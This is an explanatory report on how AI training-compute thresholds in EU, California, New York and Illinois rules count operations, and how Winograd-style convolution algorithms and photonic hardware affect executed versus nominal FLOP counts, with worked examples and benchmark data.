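# FLOP-based training-compute thresholds under Winograd-style algorithms and photonic hardware

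## What a training-compute threshold measures

Several governments identify the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. The developer feeds the model text or images, compares its output with the desired output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this for many examples. Nearly all of that work consists of multiplications and additions. Their total is the model's training compute, and a compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or rule treats a model differently. The European Union (EU) sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, and California sets its threshold at 10^26.

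Winograd-style algorithms compute the same result with fewer multiplications. Photonic processors multiply and add by modulating and combining light, and they use a different amount of energy than electronic chips. Whether either affects a training-compute threshold depends on exactly what the regulator counts.

### Operations, speeds and pairs

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. Computers store floating-point numbers as a string of digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation, which writes 0.00052 as 5.2 × 10^-4. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster, while the legal thresholds count the total number of operations.

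Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed the cluster would perform 10^25 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and at 40% utilisation the same work takes about 29 days. A developer with slower chips takes longer to reach the threshold but performs the same number of operations to get there.

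Most of the operations in a neural network are part of multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. A multiply-accumulate counts as two FLOP. Engineers sometimes quote multiply-accumulates instead of FLOP, which halves the figure. A FLOP total gives additions and multiplications equal weight, although a multiplication generally takes more circuitry and energy than an addition of the same precision. An algorithm that replaces multiplications with extra additions therefore lowers the FLOP total by less than it lowers the number of multiplications, and may not lower the total at all.

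### Convolution and matrix multiplication

Multiply-accumulates in a neural network mostly belong to one of two larger computations. The first is convolution, in which a small grid of weights, the filter, slides across a picture. At each position the computer multiplies every filter weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products to get one output number. Take a picture three pixels wide and three high, bright on the left and dark on the right, and a filter of two by two:

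```
Picture        Filter        Output
9  9  1        1  -1         0  16
9  9  1        1  -1         0  16
9  9  1
```

The filter fits into the picture at four positions. At the top left it covers four 9s, and the sum is 9 − 9 + 9 − 9 = 0. One step to the right it covers two 9s and two 1s, and the sum is 9 − 1 + 9 − 1 = 16. The two bottom positions give the same sums. The large numbers mark where bright meets dark, so this filter detects vertical edges. A trained network learns its filter weights during training instead of having them chosen by hand.

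Each of the four outputs takes four multiply-accumulates, for a total of 16, or 32 FLOP by the usual convention. (A strict count gives 28, since the first product in each sum has nothing to be added to.) Because the windows overlap, the middle pixel enters all four outputs. The textbook method multiplies it separately each time, a repetition that Winograd's method exploits.

Real layers do the same computation on a larger scale. A layer that produces 64 output pictures of 56 by 56 pixels from 64 input pictures, using three-by-three filters, needs 64 × 9 = 576 multiply-accumulates for each output pixel. The whole layer needs about 116 million multiply-accumulates, or 231 million FLOP, per image.

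The second computation is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and to multiply two of them the computer pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the entries in order and adds up the products:

```
1  2       5  6       19  22
3  4   ×   7  8   =   43  50
```

The 19 at the top left is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. Each of the four outputs takes two multiply-accumulates, so the whole product takes eight, or 16 FLOP. In general, multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes m × k × n multiply-accumulates by the textbook method, or 2mkn FLOP.

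In a language model, one matrix holds the text, with a row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the other holds weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix requires about 34 million FLOP per token. Each weight is used in one multiply-accumulate per token, so the arithmetic grows with both the number of weights and the amount of text. This is why artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) can describe compute as a combined measure of model size and training data.

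Most of the arithmetic in convolutional networks, the classic design for recognising images, is convolution, while transformers, which underlie today's language models and many newer image models, mostly use matrix multiplication. A convolution can be rewritten as a matrix multiplication by making each window of the picture a row of a matrix and the filter a column, and the example above then takes the same 16 multiplications. But the shortcuts for the two computations differ, and the models that most worry regulators are mainly transformers.

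### Why lawmakers count operations

A count of additions and multiplications is an odd measure of danger, and its appeal is largely practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using it. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training and knows it before release, when nobody has yet tested what the finished model can do. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold applies to well-funded developers and not to small ones. The study also acknowledges that the link between compute and capability has weakened as training methods have diversified. It therefore recommends using the threshold to pick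 out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and cautions against expecting it to track a fixed level of capability over the years.

### The thresholds in current law

The EU has two training-compute thresholds, which differ in legal weight. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, shows the same figure after the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments. A general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as posing systemic risk. The provider may contest the classification with evidence, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

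The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, marks where a model starts to count as general-purpose. It comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the draft had set it at 10^22. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page says the guidelines are not legally binding but set out the interpretation that will guide enforcement. The threshold is only indicative, so a broadly competent model can qualify with less compute, while a speech-transcription model does not qualify however much compute was used to train it.

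In the United States, state laws set the thresholds. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirmed in October. The definition is almost word for word the same in California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Each sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) traces that number to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which predates all three laws and has since been rescinded.

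Only the California law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin a year later (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status, December 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | More than 10^23, for models that generate language, images or video | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data, a copyright policy; lighter duties for open-source models | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
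| EU AI Act, Article 51: systemic risk | More than 10^25 | As above | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission; Erben and colleagues |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | All developers: transparency report at release; safety incidents reported within 15 days. Revenue above $500 million: also a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | AGORA |
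| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | All developers: transparency report; incidents reported within 72 hours. Revenue above $500 million: also a safety framework, risk summaries and a disclosure statement filed with the state | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | All developers: transparency report; incidents reported within 72 hours. Revenue above $500 million: also a disclosure statement from 2027, then a safety framework and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

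In California, New York and Illinois, compute determines only whether a developer is covered. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York originally defined this upper tier by compute too, but switched to revenue in an amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main civil penalties in New York and Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. In California they reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). A compute miscount that moved a model across the American threshold would therefore matter far more to a large developer than to a small one.

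The EU has no such revenue test, and its maximum fines are higher. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The thresholds also cover very different numbers of models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

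### Nominal and executed counts

So far "the number of operations" has sounded like a single quantity. It is two, because there is often more than one way to compute the same thing. The nominal count is the number of operations a computation would take if done by the standard textbook algorithm. The executed count is the number the hardware actually carried out with the algorithm that was used. School algebra is enough to separate them:

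```
Nominal:    a × b  +  a × c     2 multiplications + 1 addition = 3 FLOP
Executed:   a × (b + c)         1 multiplication  + 1 addition = 2 FLOP
```

With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, both lines give 14. If a developer programs the chip to follow the second line, the nominal count is three and the executed count is two, but you can't tell from the answer alone which line the chip followed. On a real computer, the last digits may differ slightly because floating-point arithmetic rounds. Winograd-style algorithms use more elaborate versions of this trick.

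Hardware can also execute more operations than the textbook method calls for. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The EU guidelines exclude these repeated calculations from the total, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Whether a faster algorithm can change a model's legal status depends on whether the threshold uses the nominal or the executed operation count. Suppose a developer trains a model whose nominal count is slightly above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a faster algorithm brings the executed count slightly below it. The faster algorithm produces the same weights apart from rounding, so the model's abilities and any risks they carry are also the same. The model still falls below the threshold if the executed count is used, but not if the nominal count is.

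Unlike Winograd-style algorithms, photonic hardware need not change the operation count. A photonic processor can follow the textbook algorithm step by step, in which case the number of operations it performs matches the textbook count. But it may change the energy and money each operation takes, and therefore how many developers can afford to reach 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It is unclear whether a threshold would still separate the same models if developers could train them with fewer multiplications or cheaper ones.

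## How Winograd minimal filtering cuts multiplications

Winograd minimal filtering removes some of the repeated work that overlapping windows cause in a convolution. The mathematician Shmuel Winograd set out the method in his 1980 book *Arithmetic Complexity of Computations*. Lavin and Gray (2015) adapted it to the small filters of image-recognition networks in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Lohia (2025), in *NOVA*, calls it the standard algorithm for efficient inference, which means running a trained model.

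### Four products in place of six

The smallest useful case has a single row of pixels, a filter of three weights and two neighbouring outputs. Its name is F(2,3), for two outputs and a filter of size three. Call the four pixels d0 to d3 and the weights g0 to g2. The textbook method takes six multiplications:

```
y0 = d0·g0 + d1·g1 + d2·g2
y1 = d1·g0 + d2·g1 + d3·g2
```

The pixels d1 and d2 appear in both lines. To exploit this, add and subtract d2·g0 in the first line and d1·g2 in the second, then regroup:

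```
y0 = (d0 − d2)·g0 + P        where P = d1·g1 + d2·(g0 + g2)
y1 = Q − (d1 − d3)·g2        where Q = d2·g1 + d1·(g0 + g2)
```

There are still six multiplications, two in the open and four inside P and Q. But P and Q contain the same four quantities in different pairings, so their sum and their difference each factor into a single product:

```
P + Q = (d1 + d2)·(g0 + g1 + g2)
P − Q = (d2 − d1)·(g0 − g1 + g2)
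```

Half the sum plus half the difference gives P, and half the sum minus half the difference gives Q. Two products now do the work of four. If the halving is moved onto the filter, the whole algorithm reads:

```
m1 = (d0 − d2)·g0
m2 = (d1 + d2)·(g0 + g1 + g2)/2
m3 = (d2 − d1)·(g0 − g1 + g2)/2
m4 = (d1 − d3)·g2

y0 = m1 + m2 + m3
y1 = m2 − m3 − m4
```

Take the data (1, 2, 3, 4) and the filter (2, 1, 3). The four products are:

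```
m1 = (1 − 3) × 2            = −4
m2 = (2 + 3) × (2+1+3)/2    = 15
m3 = (3 − 2) × (2−1+3)/2    =  2
m4 = (2 − 4) × 3            = −6
```

The outputs are −4 + 15 + 2 = 13 and 15 − 2 + 6 = 19. The direct method gives the same results: 1×2 + 2×1 + 3×3 = 13, and 2×2 + 3×1 + 4×3 = 19.

The fast method uses fewer multiplications but more additions. Lavin and Gray count four additions on the data, four more to combine the products, and three additions and two halvings on the filter. The filter work happens only once, because the same weights are used across the entire picture. Even without it, the fast method takes 12 operations on one short row (four multiplications and eight additions), while the direct method takes ten (six multiplications and four additions).

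### The matrix form and the minimum

Programmers write the algorithm as three small matrices of constants:

```
Y = Aᵀ [ (G g) ⊙ (Bᵀ d) ]

       1   0  −1   0            1    0    0
Bᵀ =   0   1   1   0      G =   ½    ½    ½      Aᵀ =  1   1   1   0
       0  −1   1   0            ½   −½    ½            0   1  −1  −1
       0   1   0  −1            0    0    1
```

The matrix Bᵀ transforms the data, G transforms the filter, and ⊙ means multiplying the two results entry by entry. Aᵀ then turns the products into outputs. In the example, the transformed data are (−2, 5, 1, −2) and the transformed filter is (2, 3, 2, 3). Their products are the same −4, 15, 2 and −6 as before.

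For m outputs and a filter of size r, the direct method takes m × r multiplications. Winograd proved that the minimum is m + r − 1, a result that Ju and Solomonik (2019) restate as a theorem in *Derivation and Analysis of Fast Bilinear Algorithms for Convolution*. F(2,3) therefore needs at least 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 multiplications. The calculation also reads m + r − 1 pixels, so a minimal algorithm uses one multiplication per pixel. If m or r is 1, m + r − 1 equals m × r, so the minimal algorithm saves no multiplications.

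"Minimal" refers here only to the number of general multiplications, in which one factor depends on the data and the other on the filter. The theorem doesn't count additions or multiplications by fixed constants such as ½. LibreTexts' *Winograd Fourier Transform Algorithm (WFTA)* points out that complexity theory usually counts only general multiplications, although multiplications by constants can matter in practice. A legal threshold that counts FLOP includes all of these operations.

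### Where the algorithms come from

Regrouping by inspection works for F(2,3) but is impractical for larger cases. The general method starts from polynomial multiplication, which combines coefficients in the same pattern as a convolution.

Ju and Solomonik trace the idea to the multiplication of whole numbers. In the late 1950s Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires on the order of n² steps. Karatsuba refuted this with a method that multiplies two-digit numbers using three single-digit multiplications instead of four. For 23 × 41, the three products are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (3 − 2) × (1 − 4) = −3. The first two give the hundreds and the units. The tens are 8 + 3 − (−3) = 14, and 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Toom soon extended the method to longer numbers, and Cook formalised it in his doctoral thesis.

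The Toom-Cook method multiplies two polynomials by evaluating both at enough points, multiplying the values at each point, and finding the polynomial that passes through the results. This works because a few values determine a polynomial, as two points determine a line. Each point requires one general multiplication.

Suppose the filter (2, 1, 3) stands for 2 + x + 3x² and the other polynomial is 1 + 2x. Their product has four coefficients, so four points are enough. The usual choice is 0, 1, −1 and "infinity", which is shorthand for reading off the leading coefficient:

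| Point | 2 + x + 3x² | 1 + 2x | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| −1 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| Infinity | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The constant term of the answer is 2 and its x³ coefficient is 6. Half the sum of 18 and −4 is 7, which equals the constant term plus the x² coefficient, so the x² coefficient is 5. Half their difference is 11, which equals the x coefficient plus the x³ coefficient, so the x coefficient is also 5. The answer is 2 + 5x + 5x² + 6x³, found with four multiplications instead of six. The filter column holds 2, 6, 4 and 3. Halving the two middle entries gives the transformed filter above, which is 2, 3, 2 and 3.

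This calculation turns two data values into four outputs, whereas F(2,3) turns four data values into two outputs. The last step is therefore to swap the data and output matrices and transpose each one (turn its rows into columns). Ju and Solomonik prove that the swap does not change the number of multiplications. PyPI's *wincnn*, a small program that generates the matrices for any tile size, performs the swap and then multiplies everything out symbolically to confirm that the result is an exact convolution.

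Winograd's own construction is more general and uses the Chinese remainder theorem. For whole numbers, the theorem implies that the remainders on division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. One can therefore multiply 2 by 4 using only remainders. On division by 3, the remainders are 2 and 1, and their product leaves 2. On division by 5, they are 2 and 4, and their product leaves 3. The only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 on division by 3 and 3 on division by 5 is 8. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Winograd small convolution algorithm* describes the polynomial version, which divides both polynomials by several small ones that share no factor, multiplies the corresponding remainders, and recombines the results.

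Dividing a polynomial by x − a leaves its value at a as the remainder, so Toom-Cook is the special case of Winograd's method in which every divisor has that form. Higher-degree divisors allow other trade-offs between multiplications and additions. For convolving two sequences of three numbers, Ju and Solomonik list algorithms with five multiplications and 20 additions, six multiplications and ten additions, or nine multiplications and four additions. The version that Lavin and Gray applied to neural networks is named after Winograd but is strictly a variant of Toom-Cook.

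### From rows to pictures

Image networks use two-dimensional filters, commonly three by three. F(2×2,3×3) computes a tile of two by two outputs from a patch of four by four pixels, and it comes from applying F(2,3) inside itself. Treat each row of the patch as if it were a single number, and each row of the filter likewise. F(2,3) then needs four products of rows in place of six. But a product of two rows is itself a one-dimensional filtering, which takes four multiplications in place of six. The direct method uses 6 × 6 = 36 multiplications and the nested one 4 × 4 = 16. In matrix form:

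```
Y = Aᵀ [ (G g Gᵀ) ⊙ (Bᵀ d B) ] A
```

To cover a whole picture, the program cuts it into patches that overlap by two pixels and processes each in the same way. Larger tiles waste less on the overlap:

| Algorithm | Pixels read | Multiplications, direct | Multiplications, Winograd | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(2×2,3×3) | 4 × 4 | 36 | 16 | 2.25 times |
| F(4×4,3×3) | 6 × 6 | 144 | 36 | 4 times |
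| F(6×6,3×3) | 8 × 8 | 324 | 64 | 5.06 times |

The layer described earlier, with 64 input and 64 output pictures of 56 by 56 pixels, needs about 116 million multiplications by the direct method. F(2×2,3×3) needs about 51 million and F(4×4,3×3) about 29 million.

With larger tiles, the reduction in multiplications would approach a factor of nine, the number of weights in the filter, but the transforms limit the practical tile size. According to Lavin and Gray, the computation they require grows with the square of the tile size, and the constants in their matrices also grow, which magnifies rounding errors.

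### Counting every operation

The effect on a FLOP count depends on the operations in the transforms as well as the number of multiplications. For F(2×2,3×3), Lavin and Gray count 32 additions for the data transform, 28 floating-point instructions for the filter transform and 24 additions for the output transform.

For one tile, one input picture and one filter, the direct method takes 36 multiplications and 32 additions, or 68 operations. The Winograd method takes 16 multiplications and 32 + 24 additions, or 72 operations, even if the filter has already been transformed. If it has not, the total is about 100. The usual summary of the method reflects counts like these. Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition with Hybrid Efficient Convolution Algorithms on FPGAs*, write that using only 16 multiplications requires 84 additional operations, which is the sum of the three transforms.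 Tong and Huang (2021), in *Fast Convolution Based on Winograd Minimum Filtering*, likewise describe the method as using more additions to reduce multiplications.

That is right for a single filtering but wrong for a typical neural network layer, which has many input pictures, or channels, and many output channels. Each output channel is a sum over all the input channels. At two operations per multiply-accumulate, the direct method takes 4 × 9 × 2 = 72 operations per tile for each pair of input and output channels. With C input channels and K output channels, that makes 72CK operations per tile.

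The Winograd method has three costs per tile once the filters are ready:

- The data transform takes 32 additions for each input channel, or 32C. All K filters then reuse the transformed patch.
- The products take 16 multiply-accumulates for each pair of channels, or 32CK operations.
- The output transform takes 24 additions for each output channel, or 24K.

The last item is 24K and not 24CK because of the order of the steps. The output transform only adds and subtracts, so transforming each channel's products and then summing gives the same answer as summing first and transforming once, just as 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b). The program therefore adds up the channels while they are still in transformed form. With 256 input and 256 output channels, the operations per tile are:

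| Step | Direct | F(2×2,3×3) |
|---|---|---|
| Products and sums over channels | 4,718,592 | 2,097,152 |
| Data transform | none | 8,192 |
| Output transform | none | 6,144 |
| Total | 4,718,592 | 2,111,488 |

The total number of operations falls by a factor of 2.23, almost as much as the multiplications, because the additions fall too. For each output channel, the direct method adds up nine products per input channel at each of four outputs, or 36 in all. The Winograd method adds up one product per input channel at each of 16 positions. Its transforms require extra additions, but too few to cancel this reduction.

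Zlateski, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *FFT Convolutions are Faster than Winograd on Modern CPUs, Here's Why*, also attribute the main saving to reusing transformed patches and filters. They say the method is popular because it needs fewer floating-point operations, not just fewer multiplications.

Layers with more channels save more. With two channels in and two out, total FLOP falls by a factor of only 1.2. The factor is 2.03 with 16 channels each way and 2.19 with 64, which takes the 56-by-56 layer from 231 million FLOP to about 106 million. First layers save less because a colour picture has only three channels. In VGG, the image network on which Lavin and Gray tested their program, the first layer has three channels in and 64 out, and the factor is about 1.78.

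Lavin and Gray give a general formula for the cost of a layer:

```
L = α′ (1 + β′/K + γ′/P + δ′/C) · N·H·W·C·K
```

Here N is the number of images, H and W are their height and width, and P is the number of tiles per channel across all the images. For F(2×2,3×3), α′, the number of multiplications per output for each pair of channels, is 4, compared with 9 for the direct method. The other constants give the relative amount of arithmetic in the data transform (β′ = 2), the filter transform (γ′ = 1.75) and the output transform (δ′ = 1.5). Each is divided by the number of times the layer reuses that transform, so all three terms shrink as layers get wider and images get larger. The formula counts a multiply-accumulate as one instruction, which doubles the transforms' relative share, but at 256 channels with many tiles it still gives a reduction by a factor of 2.22. For F(4×4,3×3) the transforms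 take more instructions (156, 72 and 100 respectively), and the total at 256 channels falls by a factor of about 3.9.

### The same saving in training

Legal thresholds count training, which requires running the network forwards and also calculating how the error depends on each convolution layer's inputs and weights. According to Lavin and Gray, the calculation for the inputs is another convolution, with the filters flipped, so the same algorithm applies. For the weights, the outputs are the nine entries of the filter, and the error signal, which is as large as the picture, takes the filter's place. They cut the error signal into two-by-two pieces and use F(3×3,2×2), which again takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, then add up the results from all the tiles.

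Training also changes the weights after every batch of images, so the program must transform the filters again each time. In the 56-by-56 layer, each filter serves 784 tiles per image, so repeating the transform adds only about 0.1% to the forward calculation, even with one image per batch. A developer who used these algorithms throughout a network of wide three-by-three layers could therefore cut the executed count of its convolutions by more than half without changing the nominal count.

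## How much of the saving survives on real hardware

Halving the arithmetic rarely halves the running time. The transforms require little arithmetic but a lot of data movement, and the method works poorly or not at all on many layers of a real network. Developers adopt a fast algorithm to save time, so where it saves none, they keep the ordinary method and the executed FLOP count stays close to the nominal one.

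### Speeds above a chip's peak

Lavin and Gray timed F(2×2,3×3) on a version of VGG with 16 convolution layers, all with three-by-three filters. Their chip was an NVIDIA Titan X, a graphics processor (GPU) with a peak speed of about 7 trillion FLOP/s. They compared their program with cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, using 32-bit numbers:

| Images per batch | cuDNN (ms) | Winograd (ms) | Speed-up | Winograd "effective" speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
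|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.52 | 5.55 | 2.26 times | 7.03 |
| 8 | 241.21 | 33.11 | 7.28 times | 9.43 |
| 32 | 237.05 | 132.36 | 1.79 times | 9.43 |
| 64 | 394.05 | 266.48 | 1.48 times | 9.37 |

At middle batch sizes cuDNN switched to a very slow routine, probably because of a bug, which inflated Winograd's sevenfold speed-up at eight images. The figures for 1 and 64 images are a fairer measure of Winograd's advantage.

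All the effective speeds in the last column exceed the chip's peak because Lavin and Gray divided the nominal count, which is the FLOP the direct method would need, by the running time. For 64 images, that count is about 2,500 billion FLOP, and dividing it by 0.266 seconds gives 9.37 trillion FLOP/s. But the algorithm cuts the total by a factor of about 2.2 in these layers, so the chip executed only about 1,125 billion FLOP, at a true speed of about 4.2 trillion FLOP/s. Utilisation in the same run was 135% on the nominal count and 61% on the executed count, so an official estimate based on chip time has to specify which figure it uses.

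At 64 images, the Winograd program cut arithmetic 2.2-fold but ran only 1.48 times as fast as cuDNN, because it used less of the chip's capacity. cuDNN reached 91% of the peak on the nominal count.

### Rounding error

Larger tiles save more multiplications but magnify rounding errors. Lavin and Gray measured the largest error in any output, using random data. Zlateski and colleagues measured the average error over the layers of VGG and AlexNet, an older image network. The two columns are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything:

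| Method | Largest error, last VGG layers (Lavin and Gray) | Average error (Zlateski and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.43 × 10^-4 | 1.11 × 10^-6 |
| 4 × 4 patch, F(2×2,3×3) | 4.20 × 10^-5 | not given |
| 6 × 6 patch, F(4×4,3×3) | 1.08 × 10^-3 | 7.03 × 10^-6 |
| 8 × 8 patch, F(6×6,3×3) | not given | 1.24 × 10^-3 |

The smallest tile is more accurate than direct convolution because its transforms are simple and each running sum has one product per channel instead of nine. The error of F(4×4,3×3) is several times larger than that of direct convolution, and the error of the next size up is about a thousand times larger. But when Lavin and Gray stored the data as 16-bit numbers, every method they tested had the same error, because rounding the inputs introduced far more error than anything else.

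In 2018, according to Zlateski and colleagues, the major libraries used patches of at most six by six pixels. Some libraries have since adopted larger ones. *AirWino* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three libraries for ARM processors, the type in most phones, that offer F(6×6,3×3), which uses eight-by-eight patches.

### Trouble at eight bits

Developers often run a trained model with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values, and larger tiles lose much more accuracy at that precision. Andri, Bussolino and colleagues (2022), in *Going Further With Winograd Convolutions*, calculate that an exact F(4×4,3×3) needs ten extra bits for the transformed weights and eight for the transformed data. In their tests, the image classifier ResNet-34 was 72.6% accurate at full precision, 71.4% with 8-bit F(2×2,3×3) and 59.0% with 8-bit F(4×4,3×3).

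This happens because the transform stretches some positions in the patch far more than others, so a single scale for all 36 positions is too coarse for some and too narrow for others. Andri and colleagues gave each position its own scale and retrained the network, which raised accuracy to 72.5%. Restricting the scales to powers of two, which are simpler to implement in hardware, lowered it to 71.1%.

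Other fixes change different steps. Lohia replaced the usual evaluation points with ones found by numerical search. In a test network with 14 Winograd layers, this cut the 8-bit output error of F(4,3) from 689%, which makes the output meaningless, to 7.2%. *Fast Convolution Meets Low Precision* moves the rounding to after the transform. Andri and colleagues object that this needs four times the memory bandwidth of their own method. *Data-Free Group-Wise Fully Quantized Winograd Convolution via Learnable Scales* (2024) rounds numbers in small groups and adjusts the scales. Its test models include the image generator InstaFlow-0.9B.

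All of this work aims at more efficient inference, which a training threshold does not count. *WinRS* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that many convolutional networks still need 32-bit numbers to calculate gradients, which measure how the error depends on each weight. Winograd's failures at eight bits therefore limit its use in training less than the inference literature might suggest.

### Large filters and strides

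The standard Winograd method works best with three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time (a stride of one). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DWM*, calculate that it needs three times as many multiplications as the direct method for a five-by-five filter, and about 45 times as many for an 11-by-11 filter. These counts are for a single channel, where the transforms are not reused, so they overstate the penalty in layers with many channels. But even with 256 channels, their plain Winograd program took 69.7 milliseconds to run a five-by-five layer on an NVIDIA V100, while cuDNN took 11.3.

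They split the filter into smaller pieces. A five-by-five filter becomes four small ones, the largest three by three, and the program adds up their outputs. For a stride of two, it separates the odd and even pixels, which leaves several convolutions with a stride of one. This restores a roughly twofold reduction in most cases, but only a 1.44-fold reduction for a three-by-three filter with a stride of two. *Im2col-Winograd* instead breaks the convolution into one-dimensional rows and handles filters two to nine pixels wide.

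More important for a threshold is the reduction over a whole network. Huang and colleagues calculated it for several image classifiers:

| Network | Reduction, standard Winograd | Reduction, with filters cut up |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1.55 times | 1.65 times |
| AlexNet | 1.28 times | 1.57 times |
| Inception-V3 | 1.22 times | 1.49 times |
| ResNet-152 | 1.32 times | 1.35 times |
| DenseNet-161 | 1.25 times | 1.26 times |
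| ProxylessGPU | 1.01 times | 1.05 times |

The reductions are far below 2.25 because none of these networks consists only of three-by-three filters with a stride of one. Much of AlexNet's arithmetic is in larger filters, which the standard method handles badly. The other networks contain many one-by-one filters, which combine channels but not neighbouring pixels, so Winograd's method saves nothing on them. ProxylessGPU, the most recent design in the table, consists largely of one-by-one layers and gains almost nothing.

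### Memory traffic and the FFT

A chip can multiply numbers only as fast as memory supplies them. Zlateski and colleagues found that the Winograd transforms perform at most 2.38 FLOP for each byte they move, while the processors they tested could perform 11 to 41 FLOP in the time it took to move a byte. On a processor that could perform 24 FLOP in that time, the arithmetic units would be idle about 90% of the time during the transforms.

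This was part of their explanation for a result that surprised them. They compared Winograd with convolution by fast Fourier transform (FFT), which also transforms patches and filters, multiplies them entry by entry and transforms the result back. The FFT method multiplies complex numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three or four ordinary ones, so Winograd usually needs fewer operations. They tested only the forward pass of VGG and AlexNet, on ten systems with Intel processors, using the same optimisations in all the programs.

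On average, the FFT was faster than Winograd. On one system, the FFT was faster on six of the 12 layers, Winograd was faster on three, and the other three were about equal. All of AlexNet's convolution layers together took 58.79 milliseconds with Winograd and 31.96 with the FFT. The FFT's rounding error stays small at any patch size, so it could use patches of up to 31 by 31 pixels and waste less work on overlaps. It also does more arithmetic per byte. The comparison is eight years old and did not include GPUs, so it does not show which method is faster today. Which one is faster matters less for an operation count, because the FFT also lowers the number of operations executed.

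Dedicated circuits ease the memory problem but do not remove it. Andri and colleagues simulated an AI chip with such circuits for the F(4×4,3×3) transforms. The best single layer ran 3.42 times faster than with ordinary matrix multiplication, and they name memory bandwidth as the main reason it fell short of a fourfold speedup. Whole networks ran between 1.02 and 1.83 times faster, and with 50% more bandwidth the best result rose to 2.06. Energy use sometimes fell by more than running time. The object detector YOLOv3 ran 1.13 times faster on single small images but processed 1.43 times as many images per joule.

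### Training passes and software libraries

According to Zhang and colleagues, the arithmetic in training is split about equally among the forward pass, the gradient for a layer's inputs and the gradient for its weights. The weight gradient is the hardest of the three to speed up with Winograd's method.

In the second layer of VGG, the forward pass produces 224 by 224 outputs per channel, but the weight gradient has only 3 by 3 outputs per filter. GPUs divide the work by outputs, so a typical Winograd program splits the forward pass into 12,544 blocks and the weight gradient into only eight, too few to occupy the 128 processors of an RTX 4090.

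Zhang and colleagues solve this by splitting the error signal, which acts as the filter here, into segments, processing them in parallel and adding up the results. Their program processes each segment row by row in short pieces, for example with F(3,6), which needs eight multiplications instead of 18. On four recent GPU models, it calculated weight gradients 1.05 to 4.7 times faster than cuDNN's matrix-multiplication routine.

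If a developer uses F(2×2,3×3) only for the forward pass and the input gradient, the total arithmetic of a VGG-like network falls by a factor of about 1.6. Using it for the weight gradient as well raises the factor to about 2.2.

Developers seldom write Winograd routines themselves. *Optimizing Winograd Convolution on ARMv8 processors* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists such routines in the main libraries for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel-type processors. AMD's *Convolutional Layer* documentation includes Winograd options for both gradients. *perf4sight* (2021), a study of training on small GPUs, found through profiling that cuDNN most often used F(4×4,3×3) and F(3×3,2×2).

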